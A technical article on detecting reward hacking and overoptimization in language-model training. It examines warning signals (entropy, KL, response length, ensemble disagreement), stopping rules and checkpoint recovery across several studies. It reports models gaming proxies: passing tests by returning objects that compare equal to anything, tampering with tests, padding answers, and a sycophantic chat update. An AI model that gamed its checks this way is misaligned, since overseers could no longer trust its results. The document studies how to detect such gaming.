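# How early the warning signs of reward gaming appear, and whether stopping rules keep the gains

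## What lead time means and how it is measured

Reward gaming, or reward hacking, occurs when a machine-learning system earns a high score in training without doing the task its designers intended. It is part of a broader pattern called overoptimization, in which true performance rises, peaks and then falls during training while the training score keeps climbing. The aim is to stop near the peak. Researchers have proposed warning signals that should show trouble coming and stopping rules that end a run by a set criterion, and both depend on timing. A signal can cross its alarm threshold long before anyone sees gaming in the outputs, but after true performance has started to fall. A study that reports only how early the signal came relative to visible gaming therefore omits what matters most for stopping, which is whether it came before true performance began to fall.

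### Training on a score that stands in for the goal

The most familiar case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to make a language model follow instructions. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) describe the process in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They first tune a pretrained language model on 10,000 example instructions with answers to produce the initial policy ("policy" is the field's word for the model that generates the outputs). The policy then generates two answers to each prompt in a large set, and a judge, usually a person, marks the better one. A second model, the reward model, is trained on these judgments to give any answer a single score. Finally, the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy towards answers that score well. Coste and colleagues run this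 loop for 3,000 steps.

The reward model's score is the proxy reward. Lambert points out in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a lecture from his course on post-training, that it is a proxy in two ways, because the model copies the verdicts imperfectly and the verdicts capture only part of what people want. The reward models in the experiments of Coste and colleagues agreed with held-out verdicts only 60 to 75 percent of the time, though the researchers had deliberately flipped a quarter of the labels in some datasets to imitate disagreement among human annotators. Other proxies have the same weakness. A language model may grade answers against a written rubric, a vision-language model may judge from images whether an agent finished its task, and a programming exercise may come with tests that cover only some of the cases.

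All of these fit Goodhart's law, the adage from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones by the same measure. An overoptimized model gets better at earning the proxy reward, even on new prompts, but a higher proxy reward no longer means progress toward the goal.

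His example from production is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and withdrew on 28 April. OpenAI had trained it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model endorsed nearly anything, including one user's claim to be a god and a prophet. Offline benchmarks looked good, and users in A/B tests preferred the new version. Expert testers thought it felt off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that measured flattery.

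### The overoptimization curve

Proxy reward and true performance usually rise together early in training. Later, true performance levels off and then falls, while proxy reward keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and fitted formulas to it that are relevant to deciding in advance how much training to allow.

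Random noise in the proxy reward is not enough to explain why the second line falls. If the proxy reward were true quality plus independent random noise, picking answers with a high proxy reward would partly mean picking for luck, so true quality would rise more slowly than the score. But Gao and colleagues show that, under fairly mild assumptions about the noise, true quality would never go down. They think the fall comes mostly from the policy's answers drifting away from the kind of answers the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model will keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where the extra length helps.

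The horizontal axis of these plots is sometimes the training step and sometimes the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy's output distribution has moved from the starting policy's:

KL divergence = the average of ln( p(y) / q(y) ) over answers y that the trained policy writes

Here p(y) is the probability of answer y under the trained policy, and q(y) is its probability under the initial policy. The logarithm is natural, so the divergence is measured in nats. Suppose training changed only how often the policy ends an answer with a compliment to the user, from one answer in ten to nine in ten. The divergence is then 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76 nats.

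KL divergence starts at zero. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, it rose throughout reinforcement learning, roughly with the square of the number of steps when there was no penalty. It works well for comparisons within one training method but poorly for comparisons between methods, because best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, reaches a given amount of improvement or damage at a far lower KL divergence than reinforcement learning does. A policy can also drift in ways unrelated to the reward, or change its behaviour greatly through a small, targeted shift. Many set-ups, including that of Coste and colleagues, penalise drift by training on the proxy reward minus β × ln( p(y) / q(y) ), where β sets the strength of the penalty.

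### Where the gold reward comes from

Drawing the second line requires a gold reward, which is a measure of true performance that is not used in training. Experimenters have found several ways to get one.

Asking people to rate enough outputs at enough points in training costs too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used the labels to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained the policy on a proxy model's scores and scored its outputs with both the proxy and the gold model. Coste and colleagues used the same setup with openly available models and a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters. Lambert describes a variant from Anthropic, which split its preference data in half, trained a large preference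 model on each half, and used only one to train the policy.

The weakness of all these arrangements is that a gold reward model is still a reward model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot capture the gap between what a labeller marks as better and what people actually want, and that reward models may share errors. If the gold and proxy models both overrate confident answers, a policy can grow more confident without either model's score falling.

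For programming tasks, a complete set of tests can supply the gold reward. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models on competition problems, using an incomplete test harness with three known holes as the proxy. One hole let a program pass an equality check without solving the problem, by returning an object that compares as equal to anything. The gold reward is the share of tests passed in the complete harness. With both scores, they could define a hack exactly, as an output with a proxy reward of at least 0.8 and a gold reward below 0.1. In their main results, the proxy pass rate climbed to 0.86, while the gold pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12.

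Open-ended writing has no test suite, so in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a known flaw in the reward. One language-model judge scores an answer against a rubric, and another adds a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer shows a chosen irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. The policy trains on the sum, and the score without the bonus serves as gold. This isolates the planted bias very cleanly, but the rubric judge has biases of its own, which the gold score cannot reveal.

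A fourth option, for agents that act in a game or simulator, is to use the simulator's own record of whether the task got done, which is often available. Task success and complete tests come closest to what people ordinarily mean by the truth. A gold reward model gives a finer-grained curve on a much wider range of tasks, but using one requires trusting it.

### The peak, hack onset and two leads

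The peak is the training step, or the KL value, at which gold reward is highest. Hack onset is the step at which gaming becomes frequent in the outputs, and the threshold for "frequent" varies by study. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems and put onset at the first step where at least half of the sampled outputs hack. Beigi and colleagues require a hack rate of at least 0.25 at two consecutive evaluations.

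A warning signal is any quantity that someone tracks during training, together with a threshold. Its timing gives two numbers:

lead over the peak = step of the peak − step at which the signal crosses its threshold

lead over hack onset = step of hack onset − step at which the signal crosses its threshold

A negative lead means that the warning came too late for the event in question. For a stopping rule the number to know is how much of the improvement it kept:

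gain captured = (gold reward at the stop − gold reward at the start) / (gold reward at the peak − gold reward at the start)

For example, in a hypothetical run, gold reward peaks at step 100, a signal crosses its alarm line at step 130, and hacking reaches the study's threshold of 25 percent at step 160.

| Step | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Outputs that hack | Gain captured by stopping here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
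| 0 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0% | 0 |
| 60 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 1% | 0.70 |
| 100 (peak) | 0.62 | 0.50 | 4% | 1.00 |
| 130 (signal) | 0.70 | 0.46 | 12% | 0.80 |
| 160 (hack onset) | 0.78 | 0.36 | 25% | 0.30 |
| 200 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 55% | −0.50 |

The lead over hack onset is 160 − 130 = 30 steps, which could fairly be described as an early warning. The lead over the peak is 100 − 130 = −30 steps. Stopping the run at the warning keeps 80 percent of the gain, compared with 30 percent at hack onset, but that is still well short of the full gain available at the peak. If the gold curve had fallen more steeply after step 100, the same −30 steps might have lost most of the gain, so a lead in steps means little without that curve.

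The order of events in this run is realistic. In experiments by Beigi and colleagues, gold reward peaked near step 100 and sustained hacking began near step 164. Gold reward peaks first partly because a hack rate of 12 percent, though below the threshold for onset, already lowers the average. Beigi and colleagues also found a transitional stage in which the policy wrote more and more programs that passed the weak tests but only partly passed the full ones. These programs lower gold reward without counting as hacks.

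Nothing guarantees this order, however. Deng and colleagues count an output as a hack if it tampers with the tests, even when its program is correct. Under that definition, hacking could become frequent while gold reward is still rising.

### What can distort a measured lead

The choice of threshold distorts lead-time measurements the most. A signal that climbs gradually crosses a low threshold early and a high one late, so a researcher who has already seen the run can obtain almost any lead time by moving the threshold. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge this by calling the threshold on their warning score "descriptive", and add that the order of events holds for nearby values. That check is reasonable, but weaker than setting the threshold on some runs and testing it on others.

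The threshold for hack onset matters just as much, and readers are less likely to question it. Wang and colleagues dated the onset in each run under 12 pairs of thresholds. The onset shifted by only 4 steps in one run but by 142 in another, from step 301 to step 443. In that second run, a signal that crossed its own threshold at step 300 would have had a lead of 1 step or 143, depending on which pair was used. Definitions of onset also differ between studies. Beigi and colleagues reported a hack rate of about 0.40 near step 180, so the rule used by Deng and colleagues, which requires half of outputs to be hacks, would put the onset later than that. Every signal in the Beigi study would then gain more than 15 steps of lead over hack onset, even though it appeared at the same step as before.

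Smoothing can distort lead time in a subtler way. Training curves are noisy, so researchers often replace each value with an average over its neighbours. Wang and colleagues use a five-step window centred on the current step, which includes two later steps. This does no harm when dating the onset afterwards. But if a warning signal is smoothed the same way, future values can push it across its threshold earlier than anyone watching the run live could have detected. Averaging only over past steps avoids this problem but delays the crossing.

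The interval between evaluations also adds error to the lead time. If a study checks everything every 20 steps, it may record each crossing up to 20 steps late, so a recorded lead of 20 steps could mean a true lead of anywhere from just above 0 to just under 40. If it logs the signal at every step but counts hacks only every 20, only hack onset can be recorded late, which makes the measured lead over hack onset too long. The peak is even harder to locate because gold curves are nearly flat at the top. A pass rate of one half on 450 tasks has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. In the invented run, gold reward probably changes by less than that between steps 90 and 110, so the measured peak could be some distance before or after the real one.

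All this assumes that runs resemble one another, which may not be true. Deng and colleagues made ten runs of each of eight training recipes, varying only the random seed, and repeatedly split each set of ten into two groups of five. The median onset in one group differed from the median in the other by 23.5 percent on average, and by 44.5 percent for the worst recipe. For an onset at step 160, 23.5 percent is about 38 steps, which is more than the lead in the example. The error will generally be larger for a single run than for a median of five. The lead could vary less than the onset, since the signal may come early in the runs where hacking comes early, but only repeated runs can show whether it does. Coste and colleagues averaged their main reinforcement-learning results over three seeds and used one seed for most of the others, saying they had seen little variation.

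Averaging over runs can also misplace the onset. Suppose the hack rate jumps from 0 to 0.6 at step 120 in one run and at step 200 in another. The mean onset is step 160, but the averaged curve reaches 0.3 at step 120. With a threshold of 0.25, the averaged curve therefore puts the onset 40 steps before the mean. The lead that Beigi and colleagues report comes from trajectories averaged over runs. That does not make it wrong, but it describes an average run and may not hold for individual runs.

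For a practitioner, the most worrying omission is false alarms. A signal that crosses its threshold at step 50 of every run, healthy or not, will have an excellent lead time in any study that looks only at runs that went bad. This can happen because many quantities drift in one direction during any training run. KL divergence, for example, rises throughout reinforcement learning, so a low enough threshold on it will flag every run. Suppose that 20 runs in 100 go on to overoptimize, and that a signal flags 18 of them but also flags 24 of the 80 healthy runs. It has caught 90 percent of the failures, but more than half of its 42 alarms are false. Acting on a false alarm loses the gains that the run would have gone on to make.

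Estimating this rate takes runs without gaming, and studies designed to produce gaming have few of them. Wang and colleagues trained under eight conditions, and hacking appeared in six. Their main comparison of detectors covers only those six, so it measures how closely each detector located the onset of hacking. It doesn't measure how often detectors raise false alarms in runs without hacking.

### Why a late warning can still be useful

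If a training run kept only its latest weights, a signal with a negative lead over the peak would come too late to recover the best model. But most training software can save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at a given step, and runs usually keep some. If a team saved one every 20 steps in the invented run, it would still have the model from step 100 when the signal crosses its threshold at step 130. Returning to that checkpoint would discard 30 steps of training but keep the full gain.

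The signal does not identify the right checkpoint, and neither does the proxy reward, which is highest at the latest one. A team could have people rate outputs from the last half-dozen checkpoints, which is affordable once even if it would be far too expensive at every evaluation during training. It could also go back a fixed distance and accept some loss. For example, 70 steps back from the alarm is step 60, where the run had already made 70 percent of its gain. If a signal consistently trailed the peak by about 30 steps, its lateness would hardly matter, because the team would know how far back to go. But it would take more than one run to establish that the lag stays steady across seeds and training recipes.

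## Entropy, reward spread, KL and response length in the training log

The easiest warning signals to collect are those that training software already logs. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, claims that most failing runs show trouble in these numbers 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks. The book is a practitioner's account of runs that went wrong on one or a few GPUs. It recommends a dashboard with five panels: token entropy, the proxy reward and its spread, KL divergence, gradient norm, and the rate of badly formatted outputs. Response length comes up in its descriptions of individual failures. The 30 to 100 steps are counted back from the break in the proxy reward, which can come much later than the peak, so the warning may arrive after the peak has passed.

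### What the log records

Token entropy measures how undecided the policy is about the next token (a word or piece of a word). At each position the model gives every token v in its vocabulary a probability p(v), and the entropy there is

H = − Σ p(v) ln p(v)

The log shows entropy averaged over all token positions in a batch. A position with two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and one with a 99-to-1 split has 0.056. Gaming should lower entropy, because once a trick earns the best score, training keeps raising the probability of the tokens that produce it. Learning the task as intended also lowers entropy. Verma reports a search agent whose entropy drifted from about 0.73 towards 0.64 while its accuracy on two sets of trivia questions rose by 8.4 and 5.6 percentage points. Each set had only about 36 questions, so the gains amount to roughly three more correct answers on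 one set and two on the other, which is weak evidence that the drift was harmless.

Reward spread matters most in GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and grades them against one another. Each answer's advantage, which decides how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If every answer to a prompt scores 1, the spread is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Gaming can cause this, because answers that use the same trick earn about the same score, but so can a prompt that the policy has mastered or always fails. Verma describes a mathematics run in which a 32-billion-parameter model had zero loss on 70 percent of steps and still learned steadily on the others. With a learned reward model, scores are rarely identical, so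 the spread shrinks without reaching zero. Because GRPO divides by the spread, small differences in score then push the policy about as hard as large ones did before, so a low spread doesn't show that gaming has stopped. Researchers have also used reward spread to choose among saved checkpoints rather than to warn of gaming.

The proposed warning sign in KL divergence is a sudden jump, as distinct from a fixed limit on total KL, which is a stopping rule set before training. A jump could mean that the policy has discovered an exploit and quickly switched to answers it used to write rarely, but learning a required output format within a few steps would cause a similar jump. Gaming can also happen without a jump. Verma lists a type of failure in which KL climbs steadily while held-out quality falls, typically over steps 100 to 300. The suggested ceiling of about 0.5 is hard to apply because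 Verma does not specify whether it is per token or per answer, and for a 500-token answer the two differ by a factor of 500.

Gradient norm is the overall size of the weight change computed from a batch, before the learning rate scales it. It has the weakest connection to gaming of all these signals. A rare answer that exploits the reward may score far above the rest of its group and produce a large gradient, but so may the first correct solution to a hard problem. The spikes that Verma explains in detail came from numerical problems. In one case, a clipping constant copied from a different algorithm raised the norm to around a million on the first step.

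Response length is the average number of tokens per answer. A reward model that overrates long answers will raise it, a proxy that penalises effort can lower it, and changes in the task or the training method also affect it. Verma traces one steady climb in length to the way the training loss averaged over tokens, which favoured wordy correct answers over concise ones. The remedy was to change the averaging, not the reward.

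### A lead over the wrong event

In the usual overoptimization curve, as in the programming runs of Beigi and colleagues, the proxy reward never breaks down, so no signal can precede its breakdown. The claim better fits a different failure, in which the policy narrows until it writes near-identical or meaningless answers and the proxy reward eventually falls too. In Verma's example, a coding agent's entropy dropped from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps, and its answers shrank to about four tokens.

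Even for collapses of this kind, the figure of 30 to 100 steps is rough. The most specific lead time in the book is about 15 steps, from a series of four experiments in which the turn count, the number of search-and-read steps an agent takes per question, spiked before the reward fell. Verma suggests an alarm at 1.5 times the usual turn count. None of these experiments beat the baseline, and in at least two the agent learned nothing, so there was little gain for an early warning to save.

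The book's clearest case of reward hacking allows a better test. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter search agent on a hand-built reward that summed five terms. The agent earned points for overlap with the correct answer and for using words from the passages it had retrieved, and lost points for searching too often, repeating searches and making malformed tool calls. The terms other than correctness counted whether or not the answer was right, so the score could rise without the answers improving, as it can with a learned reward.

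Held-out accuracy averaged about 26.8 percent at step 500 and 19.9 percent at step 1000. By step 1000, the training score had risen to about 0.50. It collapsed at step 1302 as answers reached the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but the score collapsed again at step 1416.

The book is inconsistent about when reward and accuracy diverged. The chapter's text gives step 1302, but its timeline shows accuracy already down by 7 points at step 1000. The timeline is the better guide because it gives measurements, and on that reading step 1302 is when the proxy reward itself broke. A warning 30 to 100 steps before that would have come between steps 1202 and 1272. Accuracy had peaked before step 1000, so the warning would have come more than 200 steps after the peak, or at least 700 steps after it if the peak was at step 500.

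Entropy or KL may have moved much earlier in this run, but the timeline includes neither. It does show that the agent was making about one search per question at step 1000, so an alarm set for unusually many turns would not have gone off. Response length blew up at step 1302, at least 300 steps after the peak.

The fall in accuracy may be uncertain. Verma does not state how many questions the two averages cover. If they came from the small sets used elsewhere in the project, with about 36 questions in each of six datasets, a fall of 7 points would be about 1.7 standard errors. That would suggest a real fall, but establishing it would take a larger evaluation.

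### When confidence is the reward

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, provide more measurements on both sides of the peak. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 6,753 programming problems and rewarded it for being confident in its own answers. Each of the four versions of the reward used a different measure of confidence: low token entropy, high probability for the tokens actually written (which they call trajectory entropy), a wide gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, and distributions far from uniform (called self-certainty). For comparison, they trained with GRPO on rewards from running test cases. The gold reward was accuracy on a 279-problem version of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competition problems.

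Accuracy under the confidence rewards rose briefly and then fell. The worst run used the token-entropy reward and made three update passes over each batch instead of one. Its accuracy peaked at 15.8 percent at step 20 and ended at 8.3 percent. With the self-certainty reward and one pass, accuracy rose to 15.2 percent around step 50 and fell to 9.3 percent by step 200.

Entropy is a poor independent warning in these runs because the reward measures nearly the same thing. Under the token-entropy reward, the entropy curve is the proxy reward curve inverted, so entropy falls when training works as designed, both while accuracy is improving and after it has started to decline.

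The timing is still informative for the other rewards, where the change was under way near the accuracy peak but became much larger only later. Around step 10, answers averaged about 7,300 tokens and trajectory entropy was about 1.05. Under the probability-gap reward, accuracy peaked around step 40. Trajectory entropy had fallen to between 0.76 and 0.80 by step 50, about a quarter below its early value, and to about 0.13 by step 105. Under self-certainty, answers had shrunk to less than 1,000 tokens by step 90, about 40 steps after the peak.

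No fixed entropy threshold would have caught the probability-gap run before its peak without also flagging the most accurate run Jin and colleagues report. Catching the probability-gap run by step 50 would take an alarm that fires when trajectory entropy has fallen by about a quarter. That alarm would not have fired on the ordinary GRPO run, whose trajectory entropy was still 0.92 at step 100. But it would have fired on the most accurate run, which used GRPO with three passes per batch and a different clipping setting. That run reached 17.8 percent accuracy at step 90 and was still at 17.7 percent at step 103, when its trajectory entropy was 0.66 and its answers were about 3,600 tokens long, half their original length. An alarm set below 0.66 would not have fired on this run, but it would have caught the probability-gap run only after its peak.

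The harm from detecting reward gaming late differed between rewards. Jin and colleagues trained saved models from the self-certainty run for 40 more steps on test-case rewards. The model from step 50 reached 15.1 percent, close to the 15.4 percent of a model trained on those rewards from the start, but the models from steps 80 and 105 reached only 12.5 and 12.0 percent. Under the token-entropy reward, though, the model from step 105 recovered to 14.8 percent. A team that waits for answers to become very short may therefore have to go back to an earlier checkpoint, because switching to a better reward will not always repair the model.

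### Why some answers grew and others shrank

Answers became short in some runs, ending at around 1,000 tokens, and long in others, filling nearly all of the 8,192 tokens allowed. All four rewards average confidence over the tokens of an answer, and a model can easily raise that average by padding the answer with predictable tokens or by leaving out its working. If an answer contains 1,000 tokens of working with an average entropy of 1 nat, adding 7,000 tokens of a repeated phrase at 0.01 nats each lowers the average entropy to about 0.13 nats. Dropping the working and writing only a few hundred predictable tokens of code could lower it as much. The near-zero entropy in the longest answers is consistent with padding, though it does not prove that the model was repeating itself.

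It is less clear whether a run's answers will become long or short. Jin and colleagues found that, for every reward except self-certainty, answers became very long with 16 samples per prompt and short with 8 or 12. They suggest that the strength of the training signal determines which happens. But with the trajectory-entropy reward, one pass per batch produced long answers and three passes produced short ones, so stronger training does not consistently lead to longer answers.

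The paper's accounts of the default runs also conflict. The main text reports that answers shrank to between 731 and 1,049 tokens by step 100 under all four confidence rewards. The appendix reports that three of the four ended near the maximum length. Answers could have shrunk first and grown later, but the appendix describes no such reversal, and its comparison of sampling temperatures includes the same default settings among the runs that collapsed to short answers. Both outcomes do seem to occur, since the ablations include clear cases of each, but their link to the number of samples is much less certain.

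A KL penalty changed the form of the collapse without preventing it. The table uses figures from the appendix. The runs ended at different steps, so the final accuracies are only roughly comparable.

| Confidence reward | No penalty: peak and final accuracy | Final length | With penalty: peak and final accuracy | Final length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.2%, 9.3% | 607 tokens | 15.0%, 13.0% | 1,460 tokens |
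| Token entropy | 16.6%, 13.9% | about 8,100 | 16.0%, 12.7% | 1,038 |
| Trajectory entropy | 15.1%, 13.9% | about 8,000 | 15.3%, 14.2% | 1,170 |
| Probability gap | 15.0%, 13.3% | about 8,180 | 15.9%, 14.1% | 1,170 |

In three of the four cases the penalty turned very long answers into short ones. Jin and colleagues count this as a benefit for the trajectory-entropy and probability-gap rewards, where final accuracy was 0.3 and 0.8 points higher with the penalty. But with 279 problems and four attempts at each, a single accuracy reading has a standard error of at least one point, so neither improvement is good evidence that the penalty helped accuracy. The difference for self-certainty is larger, but it compares the penalised run at step 80 with the unpenalised run at step 200, which had 120 more steps to get worse. A monitor that tracked only runaway length would have missed the decline in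 all four penalised runs.

Response length can also rise or fall under an unchanged reward. *NOVER* (2025) trains a model by scoring its reasoning on the probability that the model itself assigns to the reference answer. When the researchers used only this score and a reward for correct formatting, training sometimes led to overlong, garbled reasoning and sometimes to almost none, such as a single keyword naming the subject of the problem. They attribute this to a mismatch between the scoring model and the changing policy. Updating the scoring model along with the policy helped a good deal, but length still exploded occasionally.

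Another version of *NOVER* added a reward for efficient reasoning and gave no reward for invalid answers. Response length then sometimes recovered without intervention but went wrong again later. A rule that stopped training at the first large jump in length would have ended such a run before it recovered, and a rule that waited for length to settle might have treated a temporary recovery as permanent.

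### Which direction to watch

A monitor should watch for large changes in response length in either direction, measured against the run's own early average. A fall in entropy is more relevant than a rise, but a rise can also mean trouble. A large bonus for high entropy made Verma's policy produce incoherent text. A single entropy floor for all runs is also hard to defend. The suggested floor is 0.10 for about ten consecutive steps, yet one of Verma's search agents started at 0.188 and another was still near 0.64 at step 750. Reward spread close to zero and spikes in the gradient norm are worth investigating as training faults, but they are weak evidence about whether the policy is gaming its reward.

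None of these changes is specific enough to justify stopping a run on its own. It is more sensible to let a large change trigger an evaluation of true performance with enough questions. By Verma's figures, an accuracy near 50 percent has a 95 percent margin of error of 4.4 points with 500 questions and 16.3 points with 36. An evaluation with 500 questions could only just confirm a 7-point fall like the one in the search-agent run, and one with 36 would probably miss it.

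## Disagreement and outliers in the reward model

Training pushes the policy towards answers unlike those the reward model learned from, so several warning signals test whether the reward model is still within the range of its data. They are more specific than entropy or response length because they concern the score that the policy might exploit. But the paper on the best-known of these signals reported no lead over the peak, so the case for them as early warnings rests largely on argument and indirect evidence.

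### Variance across an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of reward models that all score the same answer. If k models give the scores R₁ to Rₖ, with mean M, their disagreement is the variance of the scores:

variance = (1/k) × Σ (Rᵢ − M)²

Reward models trained on the same data should give an answer similar scores when the data clearly establish its quality, but their scores should spread out when the data provide little evidence, because each model extrapolates in its own way. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons with the same settings, varying only the random seed, which changed the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples.

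Suppose the five models give an ordinary answer 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The mean is 1.0 and the variance 0.02. A second answer contains a trick that only the first model overrates, so its scores are 3.0, 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2. The mean rises to 1.4 and the variance to 0.66. A policy trained on the first model alone would learn the trick quickly, and one trained on the mean would still learn it.

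Coste and colleagues tried two rewards designed to be more cautious. Worst-case optimization uses the lowest of the five scores, which is 0.8 for both answers, so the trick gains no advantage. Uncertainty-weighted optimization uses the mean minus λ times the variance. With λ = 0.5, the ordinary answer gets 0.99 and the trick gets 1.07, so most of the trick's advantage disappears.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, neither reward led to overoptimization, whereas the plain mean did when a quarter of the labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, both rewards reduced overoptimization, and adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 removed it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, removing it required a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

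These results suggest that the variance identifies many of the answers that a single reward model overrates. They don't show whether the variance starts to rise before, when or after gold reward peaks, because the main plots show gold and proxy reward against KL divergence, but not the variance.

Using the variance as a penalty also makes it unreliable as a warning. The policy learns to avoid answers on which the models disagree, so low variance late in the run could mean either that there is no gaming or that the policy has found tricks that all five models score highly. A team that wants a warning should log the variance but leave it out of the reward. This requires scoring a sample of outputs with the extra models at each evaluation, but no new human labels.

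### A second reward model trained on separate data

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) ran the Anthropic experiment that Lambert describes, training reward models on separate halves of the preference data, and reported it in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They wanted a cheaper check than paying people to compare saved versions of the policy. They used models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one series, every policy trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model, and in the other, against a reward model of its own size. Held-out reward models of all seven sizes then scored every policy. In all cases, the training and held-out scores agreed closely at first and later diverged, with the held-out score lower. Larger reward models were more robust, and policies trained against small ones eventually scored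 poorly on the 52-billion-parameter model.

The gap will probably open before the peak. The training model's score is q + s + a, where q is the answer's true quality, s is the error that both reward models make, and a is the training model's own error. The held-out model's score is q + s + b, where b is its own error. Training raises q + s + a but doesn't push b in any particular direction. The gap is a − b, so it starts to grow once the policy exploits errors that only the training model makes, which can happen while q is still rising.

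The held-out score itself is a worse guide to the peak. At the peak, q has stopped rising, but q + s keeps rising if s is still growing. In the invented run below, b is zero throughout.

| Step | True quality (q) | Shared error (s) | Held-out score | Training score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 200 (peak) | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
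| 300 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 400 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 1.4 |

An alarm set at a gap of 0.3 would go off between steps 100 and 200, shortly before the peak. A team that waited for the held-out score to fall would train past step 300, where that score was highest and 30 percent of the gain was already lost.

It isn't clear how closely real runs follow this pattern. Bai and colleagues compared the two reward models without human ratings alongside, so their curves can't be compared with the peak in true performance. Elsewhere in the paper, they asked crowdworkers to compare saved versions of a policy, which tests the reward model's predictions directly. If one answer scores a point higher than another, people should prefer it 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73 percent, of the time. The crowdworkers' ratings improved significantly during training but did not match the predictions. Bai and colleagues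 attribute much of the mismatch to a shift in the kind of answers the policy wrote. That supports watching for such a shift, but it doesn't show how much advance warning the shift would give.

A single average score can also hide gaming on one type of prompt. Earlier in Bai and colleagues' project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to even slightly sensitive prompts, such as advising therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. The researchers compared a policy's scores with the spread of scores in the human comparison data. Its harmlessness scores were in the upper tail, where the reward model had seen few examples, while its helpfulness scores were well inside the usual range. They concluded that they had probably trained too much on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. This check needs no second reward model, but it can't establish gaming by itself because successful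 training also produces high scores.

Training on comparisons determines only the differences between a reward model's scores, so one model might score every answer two points higher than another without disagreeing about any pair. In one of their analyses, Bai and colleagues shifted each model's scores so that all the models had the same mean on a test set. Without a step like this, the gap or the variance between models' scores could be large from the start even if the models agreed about every pair.

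The held-out model also uses up labels. Coste and colleagues gave every member of their ensemble the full dataset because reward models trained on less data performed worse. A team with few labels therefore has to choose between better reward models and more independent ones.

### Errors that reward models share

The most serious weakness of disagreement as a warning is that the shared error s cancels out of both the gap and the ensemble variance. If all five models in the earlier example had given the trick a score of 3.0, the variance would have been zero, and both cautious rewards would have given the trick its full score.

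Bai and colleagues give an example in which a user asks how American presidential elections work. One reply honestly says "I don't know" and suggests searching the web. The other is a long, confident explanation that gets the number of electors wrong. Their preference models (their term for reward models) scored the second much higher. People wrote both replies, but the training data contained only text from language models, so the replies were probably outside its range. The models should have had low confidence here, but they all favored the inaccurate reply with high confidence.

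Reward models trained on labels from the same annotators can share errors. If the annotators tend to prefer confident prose and rarely check the facts, every model trained on their labels can pick up that preference. Splitting the data in half doesn't help, since the same annotators labelled both halves. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their two models may fail together and call the experiments inconclusive for that reason.

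Reward models in an ensemble can also share errors because they start from the same model. All five reward models in an ensemble of the kind Coste and colleagues used are fine-tuned from one pretrained language model, so they begin with the same internal features and may extrapolate from them in similar ways. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that using separately pretrained models helps but does not eliminate reward hacking (*Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking*). Separate pretraining cannot correct a bias that comes from the labels. It also removes much of the appeal of ensembles, which Coste and colleagues recommend partly because fine-tuning several copies of one model takes far less compute than pretraining several models.

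Rising disagreement is therefore worth acting on, but steady agreement is only weak evidence that a run is free of reward gaming. New human labels on the policy's latest answers can expose some errors that the old reward models share. Bai and colleagues collected such labels from policies that they updated about once a week for five weeks, and trained new reward models on the larger dataset. In a controlled comparison that changed the mix of data but not the amount, crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose reward model was trained partly on the newer answers. A team that sees disagreement rise could collect new comparisons and retrain instead of just stopping, although annotators will still miss the kinds of errors they missed before.

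### InfoRM and its Cluster Separation Index

A flattering score and an unusual answer are different things, and the second may be visible even when every reward model gives the same score. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, designed a reward model to make unusual answers easy to find. It compresses each answer into a short list of numbers, which gives the answer a position in a "latent space", and it computes the reward from those numbers alone. Training maximises

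I(S; Y) − β × I(X; S | Y)

Here X is the pair of answers, S is their compressed form and Y is the human verdict. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards keeping information that helps predict the verdict, and the second penalises keeping anything else. InfoRM performed best with 128 numbers per answer and β set to 0.1.

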